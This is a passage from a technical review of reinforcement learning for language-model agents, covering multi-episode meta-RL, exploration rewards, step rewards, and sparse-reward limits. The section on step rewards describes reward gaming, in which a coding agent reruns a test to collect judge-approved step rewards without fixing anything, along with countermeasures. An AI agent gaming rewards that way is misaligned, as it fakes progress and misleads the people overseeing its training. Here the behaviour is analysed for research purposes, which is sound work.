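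| Training and test conditions | Sokoban, one | Sokoban, three | MineSweeper, one | MineSweeper, three | Webshop, one | Webshop, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 41.6 | 44.1 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| GiGPO, with memory of earlier attempts | – | 47.9 | – | 60.4 | – | 74.0 |
| LaMer | 42.4 | 55.9 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

LaMer's agent can read about its failures and the ordinary GiGPO agent cannot, so the middle row shows GiGPO with memory added. Memory alone raised GiGPO's MineSweeper score by about 5 points, leaving LaMer 14 points ahead. Most of LaMer's advantage on MineSweeper therefore comes from training the model to use several attempts.

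On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt and much better by the third, as we would expect from an agent that gives up some immediate success to gather information. But LaMer may also have done worse on the first attempt because it had less practice at succeeding immediately. Both methods used 24 attempts per task for each update, but all 24 were first attempts for GiGPO and only eight were for LaMer.

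In Sokoban, the agent can see the whole board, so LaMer's improvement over three attempts shows that it learned to correct bad plans, which is different from searching for an unknown goal.

LaMer's lead persisted when the experimenters made the games harder. On the hardest versions, which had more boxes or mines than in training, it led by about 10 points on Sokoban and 5 on MineSweeper. The experimenters also trained agents on four kinds of household task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and tested them on two others, still in the same kind of simulated house. LaMer succeeded in 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary RL, and in 50.2% of tasks that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%.

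Training took about twice as long as ordinary RL because each attempt in a trial depends on the previous one, so the attempts cannot run in parallel.

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to different games. Their method, ORBIT, ignores any intermediate rewards from a game and counts only how many of three episodes succeed. They chose this to keep agents from exploiting shaped rewards and games with larger scores from dominating training.

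The ORBIT model, which has 8 billion parameters, was trained on five games, including Wordle, Hangman and MineSweeper, and tested on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. A control model was trained on the same games with the reward from single episodes. By the third episode, ORBIT succeeded in 55% of mazes and the control in 45%. On Mastermind, the success rates were 59% for ORBIT and 21% for the control, which did worse than the untrained model's 27%.

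In the mazes, ORBIT and the control explored by similar amounts after a failure, visiting an average of 4.69 and 4.11 new places in the second episode, while the untrained model visited 1.64. ORBIT's advantage may come as much from using past evidence as from visiting more places. Mastermind resembles Wordle, since in both the player deduces a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses, so it is less distant from the training tasks than its absence from training suggests.

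*MAGE* applies multi-episode training with written reflections to games against other agents. It uses a varied pool of opponents so that the model has to adapt to each one. Like LaMer and ORBIT, it encourages exploration by crediting early behaviour for later results.

### Credit for exploring

*Look Before You Leap* trains agents with alternating rewards for exploring and for completing tasks, and includes a control rewarded only for task outcomes. During exploration attempts, the agent has no assigned task, and its reward is the fraction of listed checkpoints it discovers. These checkpoints include places to reach, important objects and things the agent can do with them. Training includes five task attempts for every exploration attempt.

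The table gives average success rates in three text-based environments. In the "after exploring" columns, the agent first explores without a task and then writes a summary that it can read while working on the task.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B, direct | Qwen2.5-7B, after exploring | Qwen3-4B, direct | Qwen3-4B, after exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
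| Task success | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Training on task success alone taught the agents to complete tasks but not to explore. It reduced the share of checkpoints Qwen3-4B found from 28.5% to 18.8%, and giving the trained model a separate exploration phase slightly lowered its success rate. Adding the exploration reward to training made that phase useful.

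The agents trained only on exploration are the closest parallel here to MAESN, because their training reward did not include the task success they were tested on. Their exploration transferred to some extent, since they completed many more tasks than the untrained models, but they completed far fewer than agents trained on task success. Finding objects and possible actions does not teach an agent how to combine them, whereas MAESN's distance reward trained the robot both to search for its goal and to reach it.

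The checkpoints also require knowledge of each training environment, so someone still has to design a reward. Larger models may need this training less. Without it, Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the checkpoints, and its summaries raised the success rate of a fixed Qwen3-4B agent by 8.6 points on average.

### Credit for steps that lead nowhere

Other methods reward individual steps of a task, because agents often learn slowly when the only reward comes at the end of a long interaction (*RSPO*, 2026). *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) uses a model to judge each step and adds its average score to the outcome reward. It cites RLAnything, an earlier method of this kind that consistently outperformed outcome-only training on computer-interface tasks, text games and coding.

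Some judges use information that the agent lacks. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes CriticSearch, in which a fixed language model reads a search agent's complete record and the correct answer, then scores every turn. The agent does not need this judge at test time, just as MELD's robot does not need its critic. However, the paper notes that earlier step-level methods for search agents had not been tested on tasks that require dozens of searches, where scoring each step should matter most.

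Step rewards can also reinforce activity that makes no progress. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a judge that checks whether a coding agent repeatedly tries to fix a problem and test the result. The agent can pass this check by running the same test command several times without fixing anything.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for passing the final test and 0.1 for each step that the judge approves. Solving the problem in five approved steps earns 1.5, but running a test twenty times without solving the problem earns 2 if the judge approves each run. *Lean4AgenticRL* counters this with a separate check on each step that can only subtract reward, for example when the agent repeats a command. Passing that check earns nothing, so the agent cannot collect extra reward from it by adding harmless steps.

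*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that step rewards are safe only if every inferior action has a lower total step reward than the action that is best for the final outcome. Otherwise, an agent that maximises its total step reward may choose an inferior action. Repeated testing in the coding example violates this condition because it has the higher total. Potential-based shaping satisfies the condition, but separate scores for individual steps may not.

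Designers can also remove intermediate credit before training ends. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how the company behind Kimi K2.5 trained a model to divide work among several helpers. Its reward was

r = r_performance + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish.

The second term rewarded actual time saved by working in parallel, and the third rewarded helpers for finishing, so that the model could not gain by starting helpers that did no useful work. The weights on both terms fell to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the task outcome. The extra terms could therefore get the model to start using helpers without changing the final objective. The company did not publish enough comparisons to show how much each term contributed.

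*Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) leaves the reward unchanged. It uses judgments of intermediate steps only to decide which partial attempts to continue more often. A mistaken judgment can waste samples or leave a promising path unexplored, but it does not reward the agent for an unfinished task.

### Successes from the start

Before RL, the model that Jiang and colleagues used solved 6.8% of Sokoban tasks and 1.4% of Webshop tasks on the first attempt. If every task were equally hard, a group of 24 attempts would contain at least one success about 82% of the time on Sokoban and 29% on Webshop.

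In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many early successes RL needs. They trained small language models from scratch on a puzzle in which a familiar rule sometimes stops working. When the right action was rare at first, the model in each training run learned it either everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of whether it learned the action was the expected number of groups in which that action would succeed. The odds of learning it were even when that number was about 35.

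If an action succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, about 0.8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, so getting 35 successful groups takes about 4,400 groups. At one success in a million attempts, as in the example of twenty two-way choices, it takes about 4.4 million groups. The threshold of 35 is not a general constant, because it varied with the training settings and the largest model had only 85 million parameters. But the calculation shows how a modest change in the starting model can determine whether sparse rewards are enough.

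Pretraining does not always provide those successes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models earned a reward only for producing a particular quotation. Models that gave it almost no probability never produced it during training, so they never earned the reward or learned the quotation. The same problem appeared in mathematics when models were very unlikely to produce a complete, correct solution.

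The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes random variation in a language model's choice of tokens as the main source of exploration in this kind of training. This variation explores much more than a robot's random leg movements do, because most sentences the model samples are already meaningful. But it stays close to what the model has learned to write. Qu and colleagues ran into this limit when they wanted models to go back and correct an earlier step. The base models could not do this usefully, so Qu's team first trained them on examples of such corrections.

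A progress bonus cannot replace those first successes, because if the chance of success is zero both before and after a step, the measured progress is also zero. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on finding a path through a network with ten branches of ten points each, and it never succeeded. Ordinary outcome-based RL failed, as did three methods designed to improve credit for individual steps or encourage varied answers.

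MAESN's distance reward doesn't have this limitation, because it comes from the known position of the goal instead of the agent's own success rate. Prakash and Buvanesh tried to get similar outside knowledge by measuring progress with stronger models, which solved about 65% and 85% of the problems. This gave nonzero credit to at least half of the steps, but the model being trained still failed and often ended up repeating characters or words. They suspect that steps which helped the stronger models did not suit the weaker one. If so, a dense reward also has to favor steps that the learner can build on.

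Mixing in easier problems worked without changing the reward or the algorithm. A model trained on an equal mixture of the original problems and networks with five branches of five points learned to solve the original ones. Networks with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to check two branches and then answer. Networks with very short branches did not help either, because the model could solve them by looking up neighbouring points and never learned to backtrack. As in XLand, the easier tasks had to require the same kind of search as the hard ones.

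Researchers disagree about how far RL can take a model beyond its initial abilities. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises evidence that RL mainly makes rare successes reliable. In those studies, models trained with RL did better than the original models when both had a few attempts at each problem, but the original models often caught up when both had many.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) found a small exception for agents that search for information. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions, rewarding only correct final answers, and tested it on 100 questions in which the result of one search determines what to search for next. With 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 questions at least once and the RL-trained model solved 81. A model trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions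 solved 73.

The RL-trained model solved five questions that the original model had not, and failed on one that the original had solved. The original model might still have solved those five with more attempts, since a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts on average has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row. The original model's 77 successes show why training on outcomes alone was possible here without a shaped reward.
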